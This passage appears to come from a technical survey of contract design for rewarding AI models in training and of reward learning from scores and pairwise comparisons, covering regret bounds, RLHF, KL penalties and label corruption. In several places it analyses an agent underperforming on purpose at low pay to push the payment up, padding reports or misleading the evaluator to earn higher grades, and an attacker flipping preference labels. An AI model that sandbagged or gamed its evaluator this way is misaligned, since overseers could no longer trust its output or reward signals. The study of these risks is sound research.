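Restricting the search to linear schedules makes no difference if the only categories are pass and fail and a fail is worth nothing. Every schedule that gives no reward for a fail is then linear, and the rate for unrestricted schedules is also $T^{2/3}$. With five categories, the restriction cuts the number of rounds needed to reach a shortfall of 0.1 from about a million to about a thousand. However, the shortfall is measured against the best linear schedule, which can earn much less than the best unrestricted one.

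Overpaying is no longer safe if the designer pays a share of a grade that doesn't track value. Suppose an honest report is worth 0.6 to the designer, gets a grade of 0.6 and costs the agent 0.24 to write. A padded report is worth 0.2, gets a grade of 0.9 and costs 0.37. At a share of 0.40, the agent writes the honest report and the designer's profit is 0.36. At 0.45, the agent switches to padding and the designer loses 0.205. Overpaying by 0.05 therefore lowers the designer's profit by 0.565.

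A designer who finds linear schedules too narrow can search along several lines. Moving from any schedule towards the value vector is safe, so the designer can pick $k$ starting schedules, draw a line from each to the value vector and lay a grid along every line. Balancing the grid error against the regret from testing $k/\varepsilon$ schedules gives a total regret of order $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so searching eight lines instead of one only doubles the regret.

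Two further assumptions speed up learning a fixed share. Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, assumes that outcomes are pass/fail and that profit has a single smooth peak as the share varies. The designer's problem is then the same as a seller's problem of finding the best price without knowing the demand, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Near a smooth peak, missing the best share by $\varepsilon$ lowers profit by only about $\varepsilon^2$, so it is enough to try a coarse grid of shares. The smoothness assumption fails if a model switches abruptly from a shortcut to a general solution, because profit then jumps at the best share.

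The other assumption is that the agent has few actions. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli credit *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) with a regret of order $\sqrt{ndT}$ for linear schedules when $n$ is below $T^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of agent types. With one type, this rises to order $T^{2/3}$ again when $n = T^{1/3}$.

Zuo also covers an agent that plans ahead and might underperform at low pay to push the designer into raising it. The method ignores the most recent rounds when deciding which shares to drop, which delays any benefit from underperforming. If the agent discounts future payments by a fixed factor and its costs curve upwards strongly enough, regret stays near $\sqrt{T}$.

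### Payments that rise with the grade

Cohen, Deligkas and Koren (2022) restrict the schedule less severely. In their "monotone-smooth" schedules, the payment never falls from one grade to the next and never rises by more than the value does:

$$0 \le f_{i+1} - f_i \le v_{i+1} - v_i.$$

The designer's margin $v_i - f_i$ therefore never falls as the grade improves. Zhu and colleagues combine a similar margin condition with Ho and colleagues' assumption that an agent's actions can be ranked by how likely they are to reach each grade or better. Under these conditions, if the designer raises every payment, with larger increases for better grades, the agent chooses an action at least as good as before, and the designer loses at most the extra payment. An ordinary grid is then enough, with regret of order $m\,T^{(m+1)/(m+2)}$.

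The general bound of Ai and colleagues is now lower than this and needs neither assumption. The restriction can also exclude the schedule the designer needs. In the earlier example, the system writes a general program only if the reward for a full pass is at least 0.35 higher than for a partial one. If a partial pass is worth 0.8 and a full pass 1, a monotone-smooth schedule allows a difference of at most 0.2.

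### Two possible actions

Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, restrict the agent instead. The agent either makes an effort or doesn't, and the designer knows how often each action leads to each outcome. The only unknown is the agent's type $\theta$, which multiplies a known cost of effort. The best achievable regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ if $\theta$ can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$ if $\theta$ stays fixed. Neither rate depends on the number of outcome categories.

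The search has one dimension because the agent's choice depends on only one feature of a schedule, the payment gap, which is how much more the agent earns on average with effort than without. The agent makes the effort if the gap covers the cost of the effort. For each gap, the designer therefore needs only the cheapest schedule that produces it, which a linear program finds.

Evenly spaced gaps make a poor grid, because a small increase in the gap can greatly raise the average payment. If effort raises the pass rate only from 82% to 83%, a gap of 0.01 requires a payment of 1 per pass, or 0.83 on average. Poiani and colleagues instead space the grid so that the lowest average payment needed rises by $\varepsilon$ from each point to the next. Payments can't exceed 1, so about $1/\varepsilon$ points are enough, and rounding up to the next point loses at most $\varepsilon$.

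For a fixed $\theta$, the designer can use a noisy binary search. In the effort example with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, 83% of outputs pass with effort and 41% without. Suppose the designer doesn't know that effort costs the agent 0.2. Paying for effort is worthwhile only if effort costs less than about 0.304, so the designer first offers 0.72 per pass, just enough to get an agent with that cost to make the effort. If the pass rate over the next 50 rounds is above 62%, halfway between 41% and 83%, the designer concludes that the agent is making the effort and that its cost is below 0.304.

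The designer then tests the midpoint, 0.152, with a payment of 0.36. Most outputs now fail, so the cost must be above 0.152. Tests at 0.228, 0.190 and 0.209 narrow the range to 0.190–0.209. By Hoeffding's inequality, each 50-round test has at most about a 1% chance of being wrong.

The midpoint of the final range is 0.199, and the payment for that cost is slightly less than the 0.476 that the agent requires. If the designer offered it, the agent would not make the effort. The algorithm therefore finishes by moving the estimated schedule slightly towards the value vector, which makes the schedule robust to small errors in the estimate.

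The $\sqrt{T}$ rate reflects how hard the two actions are to tell apart. If their outcome probabilities differ by about $d$, each test takes about $1/d^2$ rounds and a wrong schedule loses about $d$ per round, so the search loses about $1/d$ in total. If $d$ is below $1/\sqrt{T}$, the designer gives no reward in any round and loses at most about $\sqrt{T}$ in total.

A developer could estimate the outcome probabilities by having the evaluator grade samples of careful and careless programs. But a model in training may find a third kind of program, and its cost of effort may change. If that cost rose to 0.22 after the search for a payment had ended, a payment chosen for a cost of 0.21 would no longer induce effort, and the developer would have stopped testing.

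### A few unknown actions

*Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) assumes one fixed agent with $n$ actions, about which the designer knows nothing. It proves a regret bound of order $m^n\,T^{4/5}$, times a factor polynomial in $m$, $n$ and the cap on payments.

Each action is the agent's best response in one region of the space of schedules, and the regions have flat boundaries, so the designer can locate the boundaries instead of testing the whole space. The algorithm posts each schedule it tries many times, records how often each outcome occurs, and treats schedules with nearly the same frequencies as inducing the same action. When two schedules induce different actions, a binary search along the line between them finds a boundary. The algorithm then solves a linear program in each region and picks the best result. It needs about $1/\rho^4$ rounds to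 come within $\rho$ of the best schedule, and then loses about $T\rho$ over the remaining rounds. Choosing $\rho$ to balance the two gives a total loss of about $T^{4/5}$.

The exponent is lower than the general one only when there are more than four categories, and the factor $m^n$ grows quickly. The bound on the number of rounds is proportional to the number of corners the algorithm may have to test. With five categories, that number is up to 126 for three actions, 4,368 for ten and about 101 million for a hundred. A model writing programs has far more than a hundred possible outputs. The theorem might still describe a model whose outputs fall into a few kinds, such as general programs, shortcuts and abstentions, but only if outputs of the same kind have about the same cost and the same chance of each verdict.

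### Many agents with different costs

*Single-dimensional Contract Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2025) allows more than two actions. The agents differ only in their cost per unit of effort, and this cost has a bounded density, so no narrow range of costs contains a large share of the agents. Regret is then of order $T^{3/4}$, times a polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. Coming within $\eta$ of the best schedule takes about $1/\eta^4$ rounds.

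Agents with similar costs respond similarly to most schedules, so the designer can replace the whole population with a short list of representative agents. The profit from any schedule is then approximately a weighted sum over the list. Only the weights are unknown, so what the designer learns from one schedule applies to others. The density bound limits how many agents are near a switching point, where they may behave differently from their representative.

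This result doesn't cover the training of a single system, which has only one cost at any time and therefore no bounded density. It better fits a designer who sets one schedule for many systems. Even then, the method is slow to compute, and Bernasconi and colleagues explain that a fast one almost certainly doesn't exist.

### Diminishing returns

Another assumption is that more effort makes better grades more likely, but each additional unit of effort helps less than the one before. In *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, Chen and colleagues study one fixed agent of this kind and show that the exponent of $T$ need not grow with the number of categories. Poiani and colleagues give Chen and colleagues' regret as $m^{11/21}\,T^{20/21}$. The general exponent is $m/(m+1)$, so this is an improvement only with more than 20 categories.

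Zuo makes a similar assumption about an agent that chooses its effort on a continuous scale. The designer can then come within $\varepsilon$ of the best schedule (among those that never give a better outcome a lower reward) in about $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds, whatever the number of categories. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about a million rounds, the same as the general rate with five categories.

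Zuo's method tests only linear schedules, even though the schedule it chooses may not be linear. As the share rises, the agent moves smoothly through every relevant level of effort, so the designer can estimate what each level produces from the outcomes and what it costs the agent from the agent's choices. If raising the share from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the average value from 0.50 to 0.52, the extra effort must cost the agent between $0.30 \times 0.02 = 0.0060$ and $0.31 \times 0.02 = 0.0062$. Otherwise the agent would have made the extra effort at the lower share or refused it at the higher one. With these estimates, the designer can use linear programs to find the best schedule.

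Programming can easily violate this assumption. A program that is 90% complete may pass no tests, in which case the last piece of work produces all the improvement.

### Responses that are only nearly best

All these results assume that the agent chooses exactly the action that is best for it. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) lets the agent choose any action that earns within $\delta$ of the best, and the designer plans for the one that is worst for the designer. In the effort example with a perfect evaluator, a $\delta$ of 0.05 raises the necessary payment from $0.2/0.6 = 0.333$ to $0.25/0.6 = 0.417$.

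The designer loses at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ by allowing for an additional error of $\varepsilon$, because a step of size $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ towards the value vector compensates for the error. The designer can still learn with sublinear regret, but the difficulty continues to grow exponentially with the number of categories. The designer must also know $\delta$, and a model that has had few updates under a new schedule may be much further from its best response than the designer allows for.

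### More information in each round

If the designer sees the expected profit of each linear schedule rather than just one random outcome, regret can fall to order $\log\log T$. Poiani and colleagues attribute this result to Dütting, Guruganesh and colleagues (2023).

An agent with a single threshold shows how learning can be this fast. If the designer knows the threshold to within $w$, they can start at the top of that range and lower the payment in steps of $w^2$ until the agent stops working. There are at most $1/w$ steps, each overpaying by at most $w$, so the overpayments total at most 1. The one round without effort also loses at most 1, and the designer then knows the threshold to within $w^2$. Repeating this from $w = 1/2$ shrinks $w$ to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and then less than one in four billion. These five stages are enough for a million rounds, with a total loss of about 10.

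The search relies on recognising a change in profit at once. Zuo points out that Dütting, Guruganesh and colleagues assume noiseless observations. In the effort example, 50 rounds of noisy verdicts would still reveal the change, because the pass rate falls by half. But if the agent has many actions, the best share may beat its neighbours by only $\varepsilon$, and detecting that difference takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for linear schedules therefore applies even to one fixed agent.

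Averaging over the episodes in a training round reduces the noise, but not enough. If $J$ is 0.7 and half the outputs pass, the surrogate reward has a standard deviation of 0.71, and its average over 600 episodes has a standard error of 0.029. Reducing the standard error to 1/256 takes about 33,000 episodes, and to 1/65,536 more than two billion.

*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* considers a designer who learns the agent's entire type after each round and can calculate what every other schedule would have earned. Regret for capped schedules is then of order $\sqrt{mT}$. With five categories, reducing the average shortfall per round to 0.1 takes about 500 rounds instead of a million. When the agent is a model in training, the designer can't calculate how it would have responded to another schedule without training it under that schedule.

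### Learning from sampled agents

A designer may instead study a random sample of agents first and then fix one schedule for the whole population. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* measures how much data this takes by how flexible the permitted schedules are. Its measure of flexibility, the pseudo-dimension, is at least $N$ if there are $N$ agents, and a profit target for each, such that for every subset of the agents some permitted schedule meets the targets for exactly that subset. When the pseudo-dimension is high, a schedule can fit the sample well by chance and do badly on the population.

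Linear schedules have a low pseudo-dimension. As the share rises, an agent with $n$ actions switches action at most $n-1$ times, and profit is linear in the share between switches. The profits of $N$ agents can therefore cross their targets only about $2nN$ times. Linear schedules can produce all $2^N$ subsets of agents above target only if $2^N$ is at most about $2nN$, which limits $N$ to about 4 for three actions and 14 for a thousand.

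If payments are capped and the schedule has $m$ categories, the designer needs about $(m + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ sampled agents to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best schedule with probability $1-\delta$. Without a cap, no finite sample is enough. Bacchiocchi and colleagues found a similar problem in learning from outcomes, where the best schedule may need a payment larger than any the designer has tried.

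Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, settles the rate for linear schedules at

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Earlier bounds had an extra term in $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ or $\ln n$. The estimator averages the profit over the sampled agents for each share and chooses the share with the highest average. The proof relies on the value of the agents' work never falling as the share rises. Since the average value can rise by at most 1 in total, a small set of well-placed shares can represent all the others. Høgsgaard combines such sets at finer and finer scales, which removes the extra logarithm.

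This is the same rate as for evaluating a single schedule, but the constant is much larger. Evaluating one schedule to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 observations, while Høgsgaard's theorem requires about three million sampled agents to find the best share to the same accuracy. He did not try to reduce the constant, so the number actually needed is probably far smaller.

Sampling agents is expensive when the agents are AI systems, because a developer would have to train 11 copies of a model to see how it responds to 11 shares. The developer's existing models are also not a random sample of the population that the next model will come from.

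### Several tasks and noisy measurements

When an agent divides its effort among several tasks, the designer may want to estimate how much each kind of effort contributes to value. In *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, Zuo treats this as regression with measurement error. The designer sees a noisy signal of effort, so an ordinary regression of value on that signal underestimates the effect. If the noise has the same variance as the effort, for example, the estimate is half the true effect.

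The payment schedule can correct this because it changes effort without affecting the noise. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. If a higher payment raises both the average signal and the average value by 0.2, dividing the increase in value by the increase in signal gives a true effect of 1 per unit of effort. The generalized method of moments extends this calculation to many tasks at once. Zuo proves that learning is much faster when the designer has repeated signals and the agents are diverse enough.

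The correction fails if a higher reward also trains a model to mislead the evaluator, because the schedule then affects the measurement error. If the signal rises by 0.2 but half of that rise comes from misleading output, value rises by only 0.1. The ratio of the rise in value to the rise in signal is then 0.5, although it is still 1 for genuine effort.

The designer has less to estimate when costs are homogeneous, meaning that scaling all effort by some factor multiplies its cost by a fixed power of that factor. Zuo proves that the best linear schedule then depends only on that power. With one task and a cost proportional to $a^k$ for effort $a$, the best share is $1/k$, or one half for quadratic costs.

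### The rates compared

Entries containing $T$ are regret rates, and the others give the number of sampled agents or rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted schedule.

| Assumption | Feedback | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear schedule | One outcome per round | $T^{2/3}$ | Zhu and colleagues |
| Linear schedule, pass/fail, smooth single peak | One outcome per round | $\sqrt{T}$ | Zuo |
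| Linear schedule, $n$ actions, $d$ types | One outcome per round | $\sqrt{ndT}$ | *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards*, as Poiani and colleagues report it |
| Ordered outcomes, margins that never fall | One outcome per round | $m\,T^{(m+1)/(m+2)}$ | Zhu and colleagues |
| Two known actions, changing cost | One outcome per round | $T^{2/3}$ | Poiani and colleagues |
| Two known actions, fixed cost | One outcome per round | $\sqrt{T}$ | Poiani and colleagues |
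| One agent, $n$ unknown actions | One outcome per round | $m^n\,T^{4/5}$ | Bacchiocchi and colleagues |
| Costs with bounded density | One outcome per round | $T^{3/4}$ | Bernasconi and colleagues |
| One agent, ordered outcomes, diminishing returns | One outcome per round | $m^{11/21}\,T^{20/21}$ | Chen and colleagues, as Poiani and colleagues report it |
| Identical agents, continuous effort, diminishing returns | One outcome per round | $1/\varepsilon^6$ rounds | Zuo |
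| Linear schedule | Exact expected profit | $\log\log T$ | Dütting, Guruganesh and colleagues, as Poiani and colleagues report it |
| Capped schedule | Agent's full type after each round | $\sqrt{mT}$ | *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* |
| Capped schedule | Sampled agent types | $(m+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ agents | *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* |
| Linear schedule | Sampled agents' profit at any share | $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ agents | Høgsgaard |

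## Estimating a reward function from scores and comparisons

In reward learning, where the reward is an estimate of quality, the learning algorithm controls the policy directly, so it does not have to discover how a separate agent responds. It can also change the policy after every episode. But judgements often contain much less information than the designer needs.

### One score for a whole episode

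Many tasks take several steps, but the evaluator gives only one score at the end, so the learner has to work out which steps led to that score. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) assumes that each action in each situation has an unknown average reward, and that an episode's score is the sum of the rewards collected during it. The learner sees the score and the actions, so each episode gives it one linear equation. Suppose a coding agent can read documentation, edit a program or run tests. An episode with reading and editing scores 0.9, one with editing and testing scores 1.1, and one with reading and testing scores 0.6. The only rewards that fit are 0.2 for reading, 0.7 for editing and 0.4 for testing. Real scores are noisy, so the learner collects many more episodes and estimates the rewards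 by least squares.

If the agent always reads before it edits, any split of the 0.9 between the two actions fits the data. The learner therefore needs to explore by having the agent try one action without the other. One algorithm chooses policies with an upper-confidence rule. With $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ situations and $A$ actions, its regret is of order $SAH\sqrt{K}$, but it assumes a known environment and is very slow to compute. A faster algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards and follows the best policy for those noisy rewards. If it must also learn how the environment responds to actions, its regret is of order $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$.

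When the evaluator scores every step, an algorithm can achieve regret of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$. With 10 situations, 5 actions and 20 steps, the faster algorithm's bound is about 700 times as large. Part of this gap comes from choosing a method that is quick to compute, but Efroni and colleagues don't settle how much of the gap is unavoidable.

These bounds are of little use for a language model because the situation is all the text so far, which almost never repeats. GRPO avoids estimating step rewards by giving every word of an attempt the same advantage. It is a policy gradient method, and such methods need only the total score. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes such methods need can grow exponentially with $H$ when exploration is hard.

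The theory also assumes that the evaluator's errors average to zero. If the evaluator adds 0.3 to the score of every episode in which the agent writes a long explanation, the least-squares estimate includes that 0.3 as reward for writing long explanations, and the agent learns to write more of them.

### One label for a whole episode

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the learner only a pass or a fail at the end. They assume that an episode with total score $x$ passes with probability

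$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of known features of the episode and the learner doesn't know the weights. This is the logistic function. It gives 50% for a score of 0, 73% for 1 and 95% for 3. The regret over $N$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{N}$, although the basic algorithm may be too slow to run. A faster version needs further assumptions and has somewhat higher regret.

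Under this model, an agent's best next step can depend on its score so far. Suppose it can either add 1 to its score for certain or take an even chance of adding 3 or losing 1. If it is behind, with a score of −3, it should gamble, because the gamble leads to a pass 26% of the time and the safe step only 12%. If it is ahead, with a score of 1, it should take the safe step, which leads to a pass 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the gamble.

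The regret bound contains the factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$ and $p$ is the chance of a pass. $\kappa$ is about 22 if scores can reach 3, and about 150 if they can reach 5. When nearly every episode passes, the labels give little information about which episodes are better.

Chatterji and colleagues define the goal as getting the most passes, so a false pass counts as a success. A designer who cares about true quality would also need to correct for the evaluator's error rates.

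### Comparing two outputs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choosing the better of two answers is often easier and more reliable than giving one answer an absolute score. A comparison also cancels any constant bias, such as one rater's general strictness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), researchers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and use it to train the AI system.

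The standard model of a comparison is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that every output $y$ has a true reward $r(y)$ and that the evaluator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big).$$

The evaluator is therefore nearly always right about large gaps and close to guessing about small ones. Given $n$ comparisons with winners $y_i^w$ and losers $y_i^l$, the designer chooses the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely:

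$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_r \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r(y_i^w) - r(y_i^l)\big).$$

If one output beats another in 7 of 10 comparisons, the fitted gap between their rewards is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. If it wins all ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the theory requires a limit on the rewards.

When an evaluator compares two outputs, only the difference between their rewards affects the choice. Adding 5 to every reward would leave the choices unchanged, so a reward fitted to them doesn't show whether the better of two programs works. A designer who wants the system to abstain when it has no good answer needs comparisons in which abstaining is one of the options.

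### How much one comparison is worth

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For one comparison and one reward gap, this is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the better output wins. After $n$ independent comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the gap is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For two equally good outputs, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons. For a gap of 3, $p(1-p)$ is 0.045, and the same precision takes about 2,200. Large gaps need more comparisons because their size can be estimated only from how often the worse output wins, which is rare.

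Now suppose a careless rater records the opposite of the intended choice 10% of the time. The better output then wins with probability $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$, and the information falls to

$$\frac{0.8^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

| True gap | Better output wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | With 10% of labels flipped | Fitted gap if the designer ignores the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 625 | 0 |
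| 1 | 73% | 510 | 870 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 | 9,100 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 | 333,000 | 2.14 |

Flipped labels do little harm when the two outputs are close in quality, but a lot of harm when they are far apart. At a gap of 5, the rater truly prefers the worse output less than 1% of the time, and flipped labels favoring that output far outnumber real preferences for it.

A designer who ignores the flips still ranks the outputs correctly but underestimates the gaps between them, especially the large ones. A designer who knows the flip rate can correct for this. In principle, the designer could estimate the rate from the comparisons, because gaps fitted without accounting for flips don't add up as true gaps do. If A is better than B by 1.5 and B is better than C by 1.5, a designer who ignores the flips would fit 1.12 for each of these gaps but 1.83, not 2.24, for the gap between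 A and C. This method works only if the Bradley–Terry model is otherwise exactly right, since other departures from the model can produce the same pattern.

Raters sometimes rank several outputs at once, and developers often split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four outputs gives six pairs, which are not independent comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting a reward function to the pairs also converges on the true reward, but uses the data less efficiently than fitting it to the whole ranking.

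### Outputs that the data do not cover

A reward function can fit nearly all its data well and still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four possible outputs. In a concrete version of their example, an answer's true reward falls by 1 if it guesses at a missing fact and rises by 0.1 if it ends with a summary. The designer has 10,000 comparisons. In all but one, both answers contain a guess and only one has a summary. In the remaining comparison, only one answer contains a guess and neither has a summary.

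The data measure the value of a summary very precisely, but only one comparison involves guessing, and the rater gets it wrong 27% of the time. When this happens, the fitted reward for guessing is positive, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward will guess. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss in this kind of example is at least 0.1, however many comparisons the designer collects in the same proportions.

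Their remedy, pessimism, is to choose the output with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. The table shows the case where the rater got the one comparison wrong. Rewards are measured relative to the plain answer, with rough bounds of two standard errors.

| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and summary | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.5 |
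| Guess only | −1.0 | 1.36 | −3.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary only | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

An answer that contains a guess has the highest fitted reward, but the best answer has the highest lower bound. The answers with guesses have wide error margins, which would stay wide even if the designer collected another million comparisons of summaries.

For rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

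$$\frac{\Lambda}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take, and $\Lambda$ measures how poorly the data cover the outputs that the best policy would produce. The data don't need to cover every bad output, because pessimism keeps the policy away from those. If they don't cover the best policy either, the same guarantee holds against any other policy that they do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

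The evaluator must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the features must be known in advance. If the reward isn't linear in its features, as in most neural networks, the paper's bound contains an error that doesn't shrink with more data. The paper suggests that developers already apply a form of pessimism when they penalise a policy for moving away from the original model, since the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs that raters have compared.

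### Asking for comparisons during training

A learner that collects comparisons during training can choose which outputs the evaluator sees. *Dueling RL* (2021) studies a learner that runs two policies in each round and observes only which of the two episodes the evaluator prefers. The evaluator is assumed to follow a logistic model in which an episode's reward is linear in known features. The leading term of the learner's regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$, as it is for many learners that observe rewards directly.

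*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) converts preferences into rewards so that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can use them. Its interface keeps the set of reward functions that are still plausible and one fixed reference episode. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new episode, the interface checks whether the plausible functions roughly agree on how much better that episode is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without querying the evaluator. Otherwise, it has the evaluator compare the two episodes many times, converts the share of wins into a reward gap, and discards the functions that don't fit that gap.

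The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long training lasts, and grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the lowest slope of the curve that relates reward gaps to choices. For the logistic curve, the slope is again $p(1-p)$, so $1/\alpha^2$ is about 16 if all gaps are near 0 but about 490 if gaps can reach 3.

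As with repeated verdicts, asking the same question many times helps only if the answers are independent. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their result for rankings, because it treats several copies of the same pair within one ranking as separate comparisons.

They also prove that the learner must know the curve. Suppose B beats C 70% of the time, A beats B 80% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one curve, the rewards of C, B and A could be 0, 0.4 and 1. With another, they could be 0, 0.2 and 1. The agent can either produce B for certain or take a gamble that produces A 30% of the time and C otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 0.3 in both cases, so it is worse than B in the first and better in the second. More comparisons of A, B and C wouldn't settle which case holds.

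If an evaluator is perfectly consistent, so that A always beats B and B always beats C, the comparisons show the order of the answers but nothing about the sizes of the gaps between them. Some randomness in the evaluator's choices is therefore useful. The order is enough if the only task is to pick the best answer to each prompt, but the sizes matter when the designer weighs the reward against a penalty.

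### When the gaps are large

In the table of comparisons, the number needed to measure a gap appears to grow exponentially with the gap's size. At a gap of 10, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million direct comparisons. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) states that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model had this exponential dependence on the range of rewards, $R_{max}$. Large gaps are common in practice, for example when a question has only one correct answer.

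The choice of opponent affects how well comparisons distinguish between answers. Suppose a learner compares each of two answers, with rewards of 5 and 6, against an answer with a reward of 0. They win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so the comparisons hardly distinguish them. Against an opponent with a reward of 5, they win 50% and 73% of the time.

A learner can measure a large gap with far fewer comparisons by using intermediate outputs. Four steps of 2.5 each cover a gap of 10, and measuring all four takes about 23,000 comparisons in total instead of 2.2 million. If the step size is fixed, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the gap.

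Chen and colleagues use a similar idea. Their method divides training into intervals and compares the current policy's answers with answers from the policy at the end of the previous interval, so the opponent improves along with the learner. It also explores answers that might win more comparisons, instead of those that might have a very high reward. They prove that if an answer's reward is at most 1 above its opponent's, its shortfall in reward against the best answer is at most $20R_{max}$ times its shortfall in win rate. As a result, the number of comparisons needed grows polynomially with $R_{max}$. In their experiments, the method was also more sample-efficient than the alternatives tested.

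The proof assumes that the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, even for very uneven pairs, but real labels probably don't. If a rater presses the wrong button once in a thousand comparisons, no directly fitted gap can exceed 6.9 in the long run. Comparing close opponents also makes these mistakes less harmful.

### The KL penalty

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from it, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

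$$E[\hat{r}(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The solution has the same form as in the earlier example of the slanted and neutral answers, with $\hat{r}(y)/\beta$ in place of the reward. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further. In that example, $\beta = 1$ raised the probability of the neutral answer from 10% to 23%. Using $\beta = 0.5$ would raise it to 45%, and $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 99.9%.

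In theory, the penalty also makes learning much faster. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports that regret can be as low as order $\log T$ with the penalty, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ without it. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the online case. If the designer learns from a fixed data set that covers the best policy, getting within $\varepsilon$ of that policy takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

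The improvement comes from how the policy reacts to a mistake in the reward. Without the penalty, the policy puts all its probability on the output that looks best, so an error of size $e$ can make it switch to an output that is worse by $e$. With the penalty, the probabilities shift only slightly. For two outputs, if the best policy chooses one of them with probability $q$, an error of $e$ in the gap costs about

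$$\frac{q(1-q)\,e^2}{2\beta}.$$

In the example with a $\beta$ of 1, an error of 0.1 causes a loss of about 0.0009. After $t$ observations, the error is typically about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the loss is about $1/t$, and the losses over $T$ rounds add up to about $\log T$. This requires the evaluator's errors to average out, because a lasting bias would cause the same loss in every round.

Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy under the penalty, which may be far from the best policy for users. In the example, the policy with zero regret gives users an average utility of 1.23 per answer, 0.77 less than the 2 they would get from always receiving the neutral answer. Reducing $\beta$ narrows this gap but increases the loss from each error in the reward.

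### Deliberately corrupted labels

Random flips slow learning down but don't prevent it if the designer knows how often they happen. An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to flip up to $C$ labels over $K$ episodes, with one comparison per episode. They study a cautious learner that maximises its average result in the worst share of cases, but the bound also covers the ordinary average. In that case it is proportional to

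$$\sqrt{K} + C$$

up to logarithms and lower-order terms, and both parts grow with the number of features and as the preference curve flattens. With 10,000 episodes, 100 corrupted labels are enough to double the main part of the bound. If the attacker can flip 1% of labels for as long as training lasts, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks towards zero.

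The method weights each comparison by how uncertain the learner is, to limit the damage from any one false label. Under four kinds of simulated attack, it had lower regret than the same robust method without the weights. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the learner knows how the environment works, and that the labels the attacker doesn't change follow the assumed preference model.

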